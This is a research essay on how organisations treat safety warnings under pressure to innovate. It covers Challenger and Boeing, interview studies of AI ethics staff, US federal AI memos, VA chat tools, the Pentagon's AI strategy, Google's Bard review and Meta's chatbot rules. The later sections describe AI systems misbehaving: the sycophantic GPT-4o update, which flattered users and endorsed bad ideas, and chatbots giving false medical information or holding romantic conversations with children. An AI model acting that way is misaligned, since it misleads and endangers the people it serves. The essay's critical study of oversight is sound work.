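In November 2016, more than 520 people in Boeing's certification unit answered an internal survey. The Committee reported that 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had experienced it more than once. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the inquiry, wrote in a letter to colleagues that 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. The problem seems to have continued after the crashes. Aviacion al Dia's *FAA Probing Whether Boeing Employees Being Pressured*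 (2021) describes an FAA survey in which 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised concerns about conflicts of interest and a lack of independence.

The 2016 survey covered several airliners, so it does not measure pressure on the MAX alone. BloombergQuint described its subject as "potential undue pressure", which is broader than being told to approve something unsafe. In their comments, employees attributed the pressure to heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion caused by their dual role. Boeing was also hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model. The dual role was therefore one of several pressures, and the survey does not show how much each contributed. Only the Committee's Democratic staff wrote the 2020 report, so it is a less neutral source than the two shuttle investigations.

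Boeing had plenty of pro-safety language. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, told Congress that competitive pressure "never, never takes priority over safety", and pointed out that 97% of the survey's respondents understood how to report undue pressure. Some of them were evidently still unwilling to report it.

### What studying only failures leaves out

Investigators examined all of these organisations because something had gone badly wrong, or because critics feared that it would. This makes it easy to overestimate how dangerous a practice is. All six shuttles that flew under Mulloy's waivers came back safely, even though the waivers look like a direct path to disaster. An organisation could also overrule its engineers many times without an accident, and no commission would publish a record of it. To measure the effect of a double duty to promote and protect, researchers would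 need to compare how often organisations with that duty ignored serious warnings with how often similar organisations without it did.

Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Power to Explore*, a NASA history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers had failed to prevent a "predictable accident". But on the night before the launch, Mulloy could cite two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though neither test used a complete joint. At Boeing, a factory manager named Ed Pierson warned repeatedly that rushed production was endangering passengers. The two crashes that followed make his warnings seem prophetic, but the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified had contributed to either crash.

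The same caution applies to senior officials who say they would have acted had they known. The Challenger launch director told the Commission that with Thiokol's information he would not have launched below 53°F, but by then he knew that seven people had died. What people said and did before the accident is better evidence. On the evening before the launch, Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich, and Hardy said during the conference that he would not go against Thiokol's advice. Rocha's email and the cancellation of the military's work are also in records from the time. The evidence for how each warning stopped is therefore stronger than the evidence that passing it on would have prevented the disaster.

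It is much harder to blame a mandate to promote for stopping the warnings. Thiokol wanted to keep a customer, NASA had a space station to complete, and Boeing was losing ground to Airbus. All of these pressures would have existed even if the organisations' documents had contained no promotional language.

The Columbia investigators partly addressed the problem of studying only failures by also looking at organisations with good safety records. One was the Naval Reactors programme, which handles nearly everything to do with the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, from research and design to maintenance. By 2003 it had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It had to deliver working reactors and also keep them safe, so having both duties doesn't always lead to disaster. The investigators attributed its record largely to giving authority over technical requirements and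 waivers to people who were not responsible for cost and schedule. At NASA, the shuttle's programme managers were responsible for requirements and waivers as well as cost and schedule.

The Board gave a similar example from rocketry. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit free of schedule and cost pressure, independently checked US Air Force rockets before launch. These rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The Air Force may also have spent more on each launch or used better-tested rockets, which could explain some of the difference. The Board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, so its examples do not show how many others divided authority in the same way and failed.

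Naval Reactors also treated silence differently, teaching managers to examine a proposal critically themselves if nobody dissented. At the end of the Challenger conference, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch. Nobody spoke, and the next morning he told the director of Marshall that the matter was resolved.

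## Interviews and surveys with people who build AI products

Most researchers who study AI companies lack the access that accident investigators have, so they ask employees what happens after someone notices a risk. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. They searched academic databases, followed citations from each paper they found, and kept only peer-reviewed research with people who work on AI in industry. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews (with 27 participants on average), 28 used surveys, and only two used controlled experiments.

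More than 120 of the papers reported that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said that teams were too small and that deadlines left time only for superficial checks. Leaders often resisted requests that would cost money or delay a launch. But the number of papers that mention a problem doesn't show how many companies have it or how many risks it affects. Many interviewees were also describing the importance of their own jobs.

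The review also found improvement. In the earlier studies, checking whether a system treated some groups of people worse than others usually depended on a motivated individual or a public scandal. Since 2023, more practitioners have described in-house testing procedures, dedicated responsible AI roles, mandatory checklists and internal audits. In one study, a researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Regulation gave companies a reason to act, and some wrote policies and assigned staff before an expected law took effect.

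In several interview studies covered by the review, practitioners said they had realised that responsible AI mattered when their employers introduced internal policies about it. This suggests that company documents can influence employees, and a document that praises speed might similarly lead staff to think speed matters. But new policies often come with training and attention from managers, which could have had the same effect without the text.

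Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had previously published studies that met the review's criteria. They may therefore be inclined to see progress in the industry, although their main finding is unflattering to employers like Microsoft. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies reviewed concern older, predictive kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

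### Staff who see nothing to report

Someone has to think there is a risk before they can report it. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, whose governance team supplied templates, training and personal coaching on responsible AI (RAI). In the project meetings they observed, responsible AI came up only once, in passing. When they asked one data scientist about possible concerns, he or she immediately replied that the project had none. Another data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a template, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied.

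These employees thought responsible AI had nothing to do with their work. They don't seem to have been afraid to speak. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage had led them to associate responsible AI with race and gender, so a project that involved neither seemed safe. Someone with this view might record the pharmacy assistant's confusion of pounds and kilograms as an ordinary bug. Where staff pay so little attention to governance documents, adding a sentence about speed would probably change little. But the study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings.

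They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only people who already cared about ethics, they recruited through advertisements about evaluating machine learning. Each participant looked for possible harms from one of their own projects, first without help and then with two short AI-written stories about such harms. Some received ordinary stories, and others received ones designed to be concrete, surprising and severe.

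Participants with the vivid stories spent 5.4 minutes on the first task and 16.6 on the second, and the average number of harms they listed rose from 1.3 to 2.3. Those with ordinary stories spent 7.5 minutes and then 8.3, and their average fell slightly, from 1.5 to 1.3. A few paragraphs of text can evidently change how many risks people write down. But these stories were about the reader's own product, which governance principles seldom are, and participants listed the harms for researchers rather than for a manager with a launch deadline.

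### Who can stop a launch

Earlier research concentrated on what happens after someone notices a problem. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Rakova and colleagues concluded in 2021 that weak, unaccountable decision-making and haphazard priorities were major obstacles to responsible AI work. In 2023, Ali and colleagues described product teams that were mostly friendly to ethics staff but controlled the time and money needed to fix problems. One interviewee said nobody was hostile and there was simply pressure to release the product. Another said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

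Ali and colleagues connected this pressure to two corporate values, Meta's "move fast" and Amazon's "bias for action", which are the closest thing to an innovation mandate in any of these interview studies. But the researchers described these slogans together with launch deadlines, which leaders set to beat investors' expectations, and the employee they quoted on this point talked about getting to launch without mentioning a slogan. The interviews therefore show that staff felt hurried, but not that the slogans were the cause.

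The problem extends beyond ethics specialists and AI. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) found that even relatively powerful software engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because of job insecurity and their employers' incentives. The study draws on 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents, including people at non-profits and companies outside the technology industry.

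For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith and colleagues interviewed product managers, who mostly saw themselves as upholding standards that their superiors had set. Engineers and ethics staff in earlier work had described product managers as the gatekeepers. One product manager trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible. A risk could then fail to reach an executive because everyone assumes that someone else is responsible for it, whereas in the Challenger case, Level III managers did not escalate a serious problem because they thought it was theirs to resolve.

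In the accompanying survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% said the same of a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that promotions depended on shipping products, so blocking a launch without telling the team how to proceed would be a "disaster for the company". This supports the incentive model's prediction that people neglect work nobody rewards, although the interviewee also complained about unclear rules.

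The survey's finding that some practices were up to fourteen times more likely is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The figure of fourteen compares people at companies with and without a policy on generative AI, and applies only to adversarial testing, in which staff deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did this testing, the ratio would imply that about 43% of people at companies with one did, which is eight or nine times the share. The estimate is also rough, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing. For written principles, the odds ratios ranged from 1.8 for protecting data privacy to 7.1 for taking training. Escalating a risk was not among the eight practices the survey covered.

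*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, comes closer to measuring escalation. Of the 123 respondents who said there were ethical issues in their software, about 19% rarely or never gave their views on these issues to more senior colleagues, and 25% rarely or never felt able to intervene. The survey did not establish what the senior colleagues did next. Women were more likely than men to feel that colleagues valued their opinions, and Black respondents more likely than white ones. This is in some tension with Ali and colleagues' finding that speaking up was especially risky for people from marginalised backgrounds, but someone can feel valued and still have more to lose by speaking up.

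### Known faults that wait until after release

*Minimum Viable Ethics* contains some of the clearest evidence of deferral. Its authors interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023, when many product teams were hurrying to add generative AI. Some interviewees negotiated schedules for product teams to fix certain problems before launch and others over the next few releases. At some companies, reviewers insisted on essential changes before release but gave lower priority to those that would take longer, which can defer a serious risk because it is slow to fix.

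Staff at different companies said their employers had known about some faults in generative AI products before release but had not made fixing them a priority. Those faults later dominated news coverage. One applied scientist, at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, was assigned to a major product three months before launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." A company can therefore have the formal processes that Deng and colleagues count as progress without giving reviewers the power to delay anything.

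Some interviewees defended deferral, arguing that nobody could predict every problem and that companies needed to see how people used a product before restricting it. One approved of marketing a new system as very experimental because "there's room for it to mess up". This wording made the product easier to release. The approach seems reasonable for a tool that writes birthday poems, but it would be much less reasonable for the pharmacy assistant, because a parent who has read the word "experimental" still can't tell which dose is wrong.

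### Describing a risk as a business problem

Reviewers who can't block a launch have to persuade someone who can, and many do this by describing the risk as a problem for the company. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. The ethics professionals in *Minimum Viable Ethics* presented their concerns as legal problems, product defects or responses to a public relations crisis.

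The legal argument worked best. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, that overrides any amount of disagreement from executives. A crisis gave ethics staff unusual freedom to change a product, though usually only briefly. The quality argument avoided disputes about values because product managers already wanted a product that worked.

Many guides and software tools for AI ethics encourage this way of talking. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) found that they often emphasise financial or reputational risk to a business, and one promised "quick business wins". Managers may also recognise few other reasons to act. Those in *Implementing AI Ethics* (2023) largely equated ethical requirements with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and saw no financial value in them because customers weren't asking for them. By contrast, Deng and colleagues describe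 work on explaining AI decisions that gained support once customers asked for it.

The fault in the pharmacy assistant is easy to present as a commercial risk. A doubled dose is an obvious defect that could lead to lawsuits and terrible publicity, so an executive could have purely commercial reasons to delay the launch. A tester who makes this case might be taken seriously even under principles that strongly favor innovation.

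Suppose instead that the assistant gives accurate but much vaguer answers to the 1% of parents who write in Somali. Improving those answers would barely change the average customer rating, and the company's lawyers might see no clear breach of the law. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* had trouble justifying work for small groups like this one. One engineer wanted to improve local civic content on a social media platform, but the product team resisted because such a "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get work done if it hurt product results and addressed no near-term legal risk.

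Slow or uncertain harms are also hard to recast in business terms. Product teams often planned two weeks to three months ahead, but the harms that worried ethics staff could take much longer to appear. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had to look for evidence that a social platform would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and never saw any that was strong enough. Widder (2024) warns in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that favouring quantitative evidence can push aside what people know from their own experience of harm. A small chance of catastrophe is similarly hard to recast, which may be one reason to handle it under a separate frontier safety framework.

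Some recommendations don't fit the language of product improvement. Several interviewees in Ali and colleagues' study described cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature. A reviewer who has promised to help a team build a better product will find it awkward to recommend against building it.

This suggests that an innovation mandate could change which risks staff escalate without changing how many. A benefit test favours risks that reviewers can express in the same units as commercial or social gains, so reports about lawsuits and lost customers might replace reports about harms that are distant or affect small groups. An investigator would also find few records of the missing reports, since ethics professionals in *Minimum Viable Ethics* sometimes narrowed their requests because of how they expected the product team to react.

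### Whether this reduces ethics to branding

Critics object that arguing from profit turns responsible AI into a way of protecting the company's image. Deng and colleagues cite studies of organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for publicity, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that making ethics fit business strategy creates serious conflicts. But it also quotes a senior researcher at a technology company who said that if an ethics process is only an obstacle, "people literally will not do it, because they do not have to".

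The company's motive makes no difference to a child who receives the right dose. The objection is more convincing when the cheapest way to protect the company does little for the people affected. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described companies blocking certain words about identity to avoid offensive output, which also removed legitimate mentions of those groups. At another company, executives wanted to reduce all civic and political content to make a platform more entertaining, until an internal team pointed out that some of it was valuable.

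A business argument for safety work can also fail when business conditions change. Several interviewees said that product teams became less willing to cooperate when the company was under economic pressure. A reviewer who has always defended safety work as profitable then has few arguments left. It would be safer to use the business argument to win attention but also record the harm itself, so that the case for a repair doesn't depend on revenue.

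### What employees' accounts can establish

Interviews are good evidence of what staff expect to happen if they raise a concern, and the earlier research on silence suggests that those expectations affect whether staff speak up. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how often companies drop risks. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Google funded the study by Smith and colleagues, and a large Californian technology company circulated the invitation to its employees and partners, with an assurance that it would not see the data.

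Employees may also not know the reasons for a decision. Many of the ethics professionals in *Minimum Viable Ethics* admitted that they had little insight into product teams' final choices. Even a director interviewed by Ali and colleagues denied ever noticing an ethical problem close to or after a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a survey of 421 developers, over half of whom had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, though their regret doesn't show whether they had warned anyone.

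None of these studies compares companies whose principles are worded differently. The survey by Smith and colleagues distinguishes workplaces with principles from those without, but not cautious principles from bold ones. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) examines OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and argues that even well-developed responsible AI frameworks are still exposed to pressure to deploy quickly. The three companies differ in their products, size and leadership as well as their documents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the wording. Deng and colleagues also describe studies in Asia where technical staff played down responsible AI and often cited workplace cultures that put innovation first, but those workplaces differ from American ones in many other ways.

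Interviewing the same people before and after their employer rewrites its principles would be more informative, and the study that returned to 26 practitioners after three years shows that this is possible. Google's February 2025 change to its principles would have been a good opportunity, and OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may offer another. Researchers could ask reviewers to describe the last five risks they handled, then ask about the next five after the new text takes effect. They would also need to interview reviewers at a company whose text stayed the same, to control for changes in competition.

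## US federal agencies told to speed up AI and manage its risks

US federal agencies have to publish lists of the AI they use, and the White House replaced their AI rules between one year's lists and the next, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued both sets of rules. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), issued under President Biden, Young (2024) told agencies to promote AI while managing risks to the public's rights and safety. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), issued under President Trump, Vought (2025) rescinded Young's memorandum and told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach".

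### What changed between the two memos

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single "high-impact" category |
| Required practices | Nine for both categories, plus six for rights-impacting AI | Seven |
| Benefit test | Benefits must "meaningfully outweigh" risks | Agencies document benefits and impacts, with no set balance |
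| Who may decide that a presumed risky use is not risky | Only the Chief AI Officer | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Waivers | Chief AI Officer, if a requirement would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the Chief AI Officer |
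| If an agency cannot reduce a risk enough | It must stop using the AI | It must stop using the AI |

Vought kept the duty to stop and the strict conditions for a waiver, which are the strongest protections. Most of his changes affect earlier steps. For example, agencies no longer have to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them, or let them opt out in favour of a human.

Vought also dropped Young's benefit test, which is surprising in a pro-innovation document because companies can use such a test to justify accepting a risk. Young used it to put the burden of proof on those who wanted the AI. An agency was not supposed to use the AI unless test results demonstrated both its benefits and adequate control of its risks. Under Vought's memo, officials record the expected benefits and the effects of "using or not using AI", and then decide for themselves how to weigh them.

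The newer memo is stricter in one respect, because someone must sign for the risk of each high-impact use and must receive any comments from an independent reviewer. But Vought also wanted officials to accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level", and encouraged agencies to choose people accountable for the project's results. The US Navy's reactor programme instead kept decisions about waivers away from people responsible for cost and schedule. An official close to a project may understand its faults better than a distant one, but also has more to lose from a delay.

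### Chief AI Officers as advocates and overseers

Each agency has a Chief AI Officer, who both promotes AI and oversees its risks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 memo described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", rather than "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But they also track high-impact uses, oversee compliance and can waive the rules.

Chief AI Officers already had this double role under Biden. Young told them to advocate the benefits of AI and remove barriers to it, while also managing its risks and deciding on waivers. Congress once split the nuclear regulator to separate promotion from protection, but both administrations gave the two jobs to one person at each agency. That person may also have other duties. In September 2025, for example, the Chief AI Officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs was also its chief technology officer (U.S. House of Representatives,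 2025).

The larger change was in which decisions these officers must make themselves. Suppose a hospital's AI tool falls into a category that OMB presumes to be risky, but the project team thinks the tool should be exempt. Under the 2024 rules, the Chief AI Officer had to decide personally, using a written risk assessment. Under the 2025 rules, a lower official can decide and notify the officer, and the decision stands unless the officer overturns it.

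### What the agencies' lists show

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared the lists from before and after the change. In 2024, agencies placed 351 uses, or 16.5% of the total, in the two risk categories. In 2025, they labelled 445 uses high-impact, about a quarter more, but the list had grown so much that these made up only 12.3% of it.

Part of the fall comes from a change in NASA's reporting rather than from attitudes to risk. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 high-impact share would be about 14%, so the reporting change accounts for roughly two-fifths of the fall.

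The best test is to compare how agencies labeled the same AI uses under both sets of rules. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. Eight others gained the label. Reversing all of these changes would raise the share of uses flagged in 2025 by less than one percentage point. But this comparison leaves out about 140 uses flagged in 2024 that Brookings could not match, and any new uses that agencies would have flagged under the old rules.

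Agencies also reported 110 uses that belonged to a presumed high-impact category but that they judged not to be high-impact. If they had labelled all of these high-impact, the share would have been about 15%. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's rules, thought it could be a loophole, since AI often informs a person who then decides. However, Young's definitions of risky AI also referred to "a principal basis", so officials could have made a similar argument in 2024.

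Agencies were also slow to add safeguards under the more cautious memo. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported an early count of the 2024 lists, in which agencies had identified 227 risky uses and 206 of them had received extensions of up to a year. Agencies had therefore deferred at least some required safeguards for 91% of these uses before any pro-innovation memo was issued. Vought's new deadline was four months after the longest extensions would have expired.

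When that deadline came in April 2026, some agencies had met the requirements, some had reclassified uses, and a few appeared to have missed it, according to FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. The Department of Homeland Security published its details only in July, when it also retired some uses (FedScoop, 2026). Several agencies removed high-impact labels around the deadline, a year after the memo. Agencies now had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply, which gave them a much stronger reason to remove the label. This timing suggests that the deadline influenced these removals more than the memo's general tone did, though some officials may have looked closely for the first time and corrected honest mistakes.

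OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report waivers, but an agency needs no waiver for an exempt pilot or for a use it has decided is not high-impact. A low number of waivers would therefore be weak evidence that agencies rarely skip safeguards. The published details are also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about risk measures, although an agency may take a precaution without describing it.

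The lists show that agencies labelled a smaller share of their AI as risky and that most of the uses Brookings could trace kept their labels, but they are not enough to isolate the effect of the pro-innovation wording. Every civilian agency received the new memo at once, so there is no comparison group, and the same memo changed the categories. Agencies also reported nearly 70% more uses and began to list common commercial products separately. The government was cutting its workforce too, and recently hired AI specialists were among the easiest to dismiss. With fewer specialists, an agency might miss risks even if its leaders wanted to find them.

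Some evidence suggests that federal staff respond to such language. Brookings also interviewed current and former technologists from eight agencies, and reports that White House directives under both presidents often gave them cover to try new things in a risk-averse culture. This supports the case for innovation mandates, since some useful projects might otherwise never have started. The interviews do not show whether the same directives also made anyone less willing to report a fault.

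### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides medical care to former members of the military, listed 367 uses of AI in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). It accounts for most of the government's high-impact uses, so its officials are clearly willing to apply that label. The VA's *Building the Future* (2025) also promises to "rapidly expand access" to general-purpose AI tools for staff.

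*Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), from the VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examined two of these tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Inspectors found 135 prompts that employees had shared with colleagues for use in the tools. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

VA was also testing Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the notes. It labelled the scribe high-impact and applied safeguards such as testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not label the chat tools high-impact, so they did not get those safeguards, although staff were using them for much the same job. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility. The inspectors rejected the comparison because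 a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that may be wrong. They cited a study of AI-written clinical notes in which 1.5% of the output was fabricated, and 44% of those errors could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected.

The inspectors concluded that leaders' emphasis on reducing barriers to innovation had "influenced oversight decisions". One AI leader told them that the guidance was to minimise unnecessary bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This closely resembles Vought's phrase about the lowest appropriate level, but Vought was referring to "trained and accountable" officials who would assess and accept risks. At VA, much of the responsibility went to clinicians writing their own prompts with help from tip sheets.

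This is unusually direct evidence that an innovation mandate affected oversight, because a VA leader involved cited the memo's instructions as a reason. It does not show what the leader would have done without the memo. The interview took place after VA had made the tools available, so the leader may have been defending a choice made for other reasons. Leaders also told the inspectors that they considered some safeguards impractical. A comparison with how VA classified the same tools under the 2024 memo would help, but the inspectors did not report one. They noted that the 2025 memo also requires risk management in proportion to the expected risk, so if the leader was following the memo, it was only the part that called for speed.

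The inspectors found little sign that problems with the tools could reach senior people. In a preliminary warning in January 2026, VA OIG (2026) stated that the department's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. Staff file about 180,000 patient safety reports a year. The inspectors searched these for any mention of AI and found none. That result is almost no evidence of how many errors AI caused, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. If a tool left an allergy out of a patient's notes and the patient then received the wrong drug, a safety manager might file the case as a medication error.

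VA's own patient safety centre had tried to get involved, but its AI lead said its attempts to make contact led to only one meeting with the office responsible for digital health. In 2025 the centre asked for AI to be added to the reporting form, which VA shares with the military, but got no formal decision. After the inspectors' January warning, VA gave the centre a seat on a committee that assesses AI and planned to add AI to the form. As in the experiment on the deaf effect, the same concern got more of a response when it came from a more authoritative source.

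In May 2026 the department largely accepted the inspectors' recommendations. It promised rules and quality checks for clinical use of the chat tools by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning, but its plan for these measures did not include suspending clinical use in the meantime. The department thus deferred action on a risk that its senior officials now know about. FedScoop had counted VA among the agencies that met the April 2026 deadline. Both FedScoop's count and the inspectors' findings can be correct, because the deadline applied only to uses labeled high-impact.

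### The Defense Department's "barriers" and "blockers"

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, was much blunter. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, it told its leaders to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define "alignment", which in AI research usually refers to AI systems' goals. It may mean that here, but the passage is about the speed of adoption, so it might instead mean agreement among military offices.

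On either reading, the secretary has already decided the outcome of the comparison. Company benefit tests at least require someone to weigh the benefits and risks of a particular product. Under this strategy, an officer who wants to delay a system has to argue that it is an exception to the secretary's general conclusion.

The strategy also changes what staff escalate. It lists "blockers" that the department must eliminate, including obstacles in testing, certification and security approval. A "Barrier Removal Board", set up by the under secretary for research and engineering, meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It can also "escalate blockers for immediate resolution". A team whose project is waiting for a safety test could therefore escalate the test as a blocker. A Chief AI Officer at a civilian agency who grants a waiver must justify it with a written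 risk assessment of the specific system, but the strategy does not require this of the board.

Other instructions reward speed more directly. The department wants to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and project leaders must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI. The strategy requires no similar count of faults or accidents. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, measuring only speed will draw effort away from looking for faults. These targets probably affect behaviour more than the sentence about alignment does, but an investigator would have trouble separating their effects because the same memo introduced both.

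*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a critical commentary, argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". That is a fair description of the board's powers, but the strategy doesn't show how the board has used them. The secretary's argument is also stronger in war than in most offices, because soldiers may die if an enemy adopts a useful system first. But they may also die if their own system fails, which is why armed forces test equipment before relying on it. Outsiders will find it hard to learn which risk the department puts first in practice, because it does not have to publish a list of its individual AI uses.

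## Warnings after which AI companies went ahead

AI companies don't have to publish their employees' warnings. Outsiders learn about them mainly when someone leaks messages, a government sues, or a company explains a mistake that its customers have already noticed. In four episodes, there is enough evidence to trace how a concern moved towards the people who went ahead. All four became public because something went wrong or somebody objected, so they cannot show how often companies ignore warnings.

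### Google's risk assessment of Bard

In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Bard, the company's answer to OpenAI's ChatGPT, because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, the New York Times reported that April. Their director, Jen Gennai, then edited their assessment. Two people who knew about the process told the newspaper that she had deleted the recommendation and played down the risks. Google released Bard on 21 March.

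Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

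On either account, people who could have stopped the launch received a list of risks but apparently not the reviewers' conclusion. An executive can learn how serious the problem is from reading that two trained reviewers would not release this chatbot, but not from reading that it may give false medical advice, which is true of every chatbot. A count of escalated reports would not distinguish between these two warnings.

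According to Gennai, Google's use of the word "experiment" removed the reviewers' right to recommend delay. Within two months, Google had opened the experiment to users in more than 180 countries. NASA's staff had made a similar choice of wording when they kept O-ring damage out of a senior manager's log by not classifying it as an anomaly.

Google's leaders wanted to move quickly. In January 2023 the Times described internal slides in which Google planned to recalibrate the risk it would take with AI and create a faster route through review. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told senior reviewers that AI was the company's priority. The slides are the closest thing to an innovation mandate in any of the four episodes, but nobody has reported that Gennai or the senior leaders cited them when they dealt with Bard.

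According to the Times, Google considered Meena, a chatbot that preceded Bard, too risky to release in 2020. Google's 2018 AI Principles, including their benefit test, applied to both chatbots, so they do not explain why Google released Bard. By 2023 a rival had released ChatGPT and Google's leaders had changed their priorities. Bard may also have been safer than Meena, though evidently not safe enough for the two reviewers. Google rewrote the principles only in 2025, two years after Bard's release, which fits the idea that the text merely reflects what leaders already want.

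### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed their ideas, including bad ones. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

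Before this launch, some expert testers gave a vague warning that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, OpenAI wrote in a later review of the mistake. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but nobody explicitly reported it during hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. Its other tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which compare how users respond to the old and new versions. The company said it went ahead because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

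The favourable numbers therefore outweighed the testers' unease. But they were poor evidence that the unease was misplaced, because people tend to like flattery, so a chatbot that flatters users will score better on a test of whether they like it. Much like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had a concern but no data to quantify it.

In May OpenAI said that launching the update had been the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even if staff can't measure them precisely and the A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its measurements of deception and false statements to track progress, but they couldn't directly block a launch. Testers now need less proof, because a well-founded impression can be enough to stop a launch.

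OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already included a principle against flattering users. The principle did little good because the company had no deployment test for it. Almost everything known about this episode comes from OpenAI, which did not name the person who approved the launch and did not blame a deadline.

### Meta's standards for its chatbots

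In August 2025 Reuters described an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot answers to treat as acceptable. It allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children and to produce false medical information. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples about children after Reuters asked about them. It said those examples were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and admitted that it had enforced its rules inconsistently. Reuters reported that Meta had not revised some other passages the news agency had asked about. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

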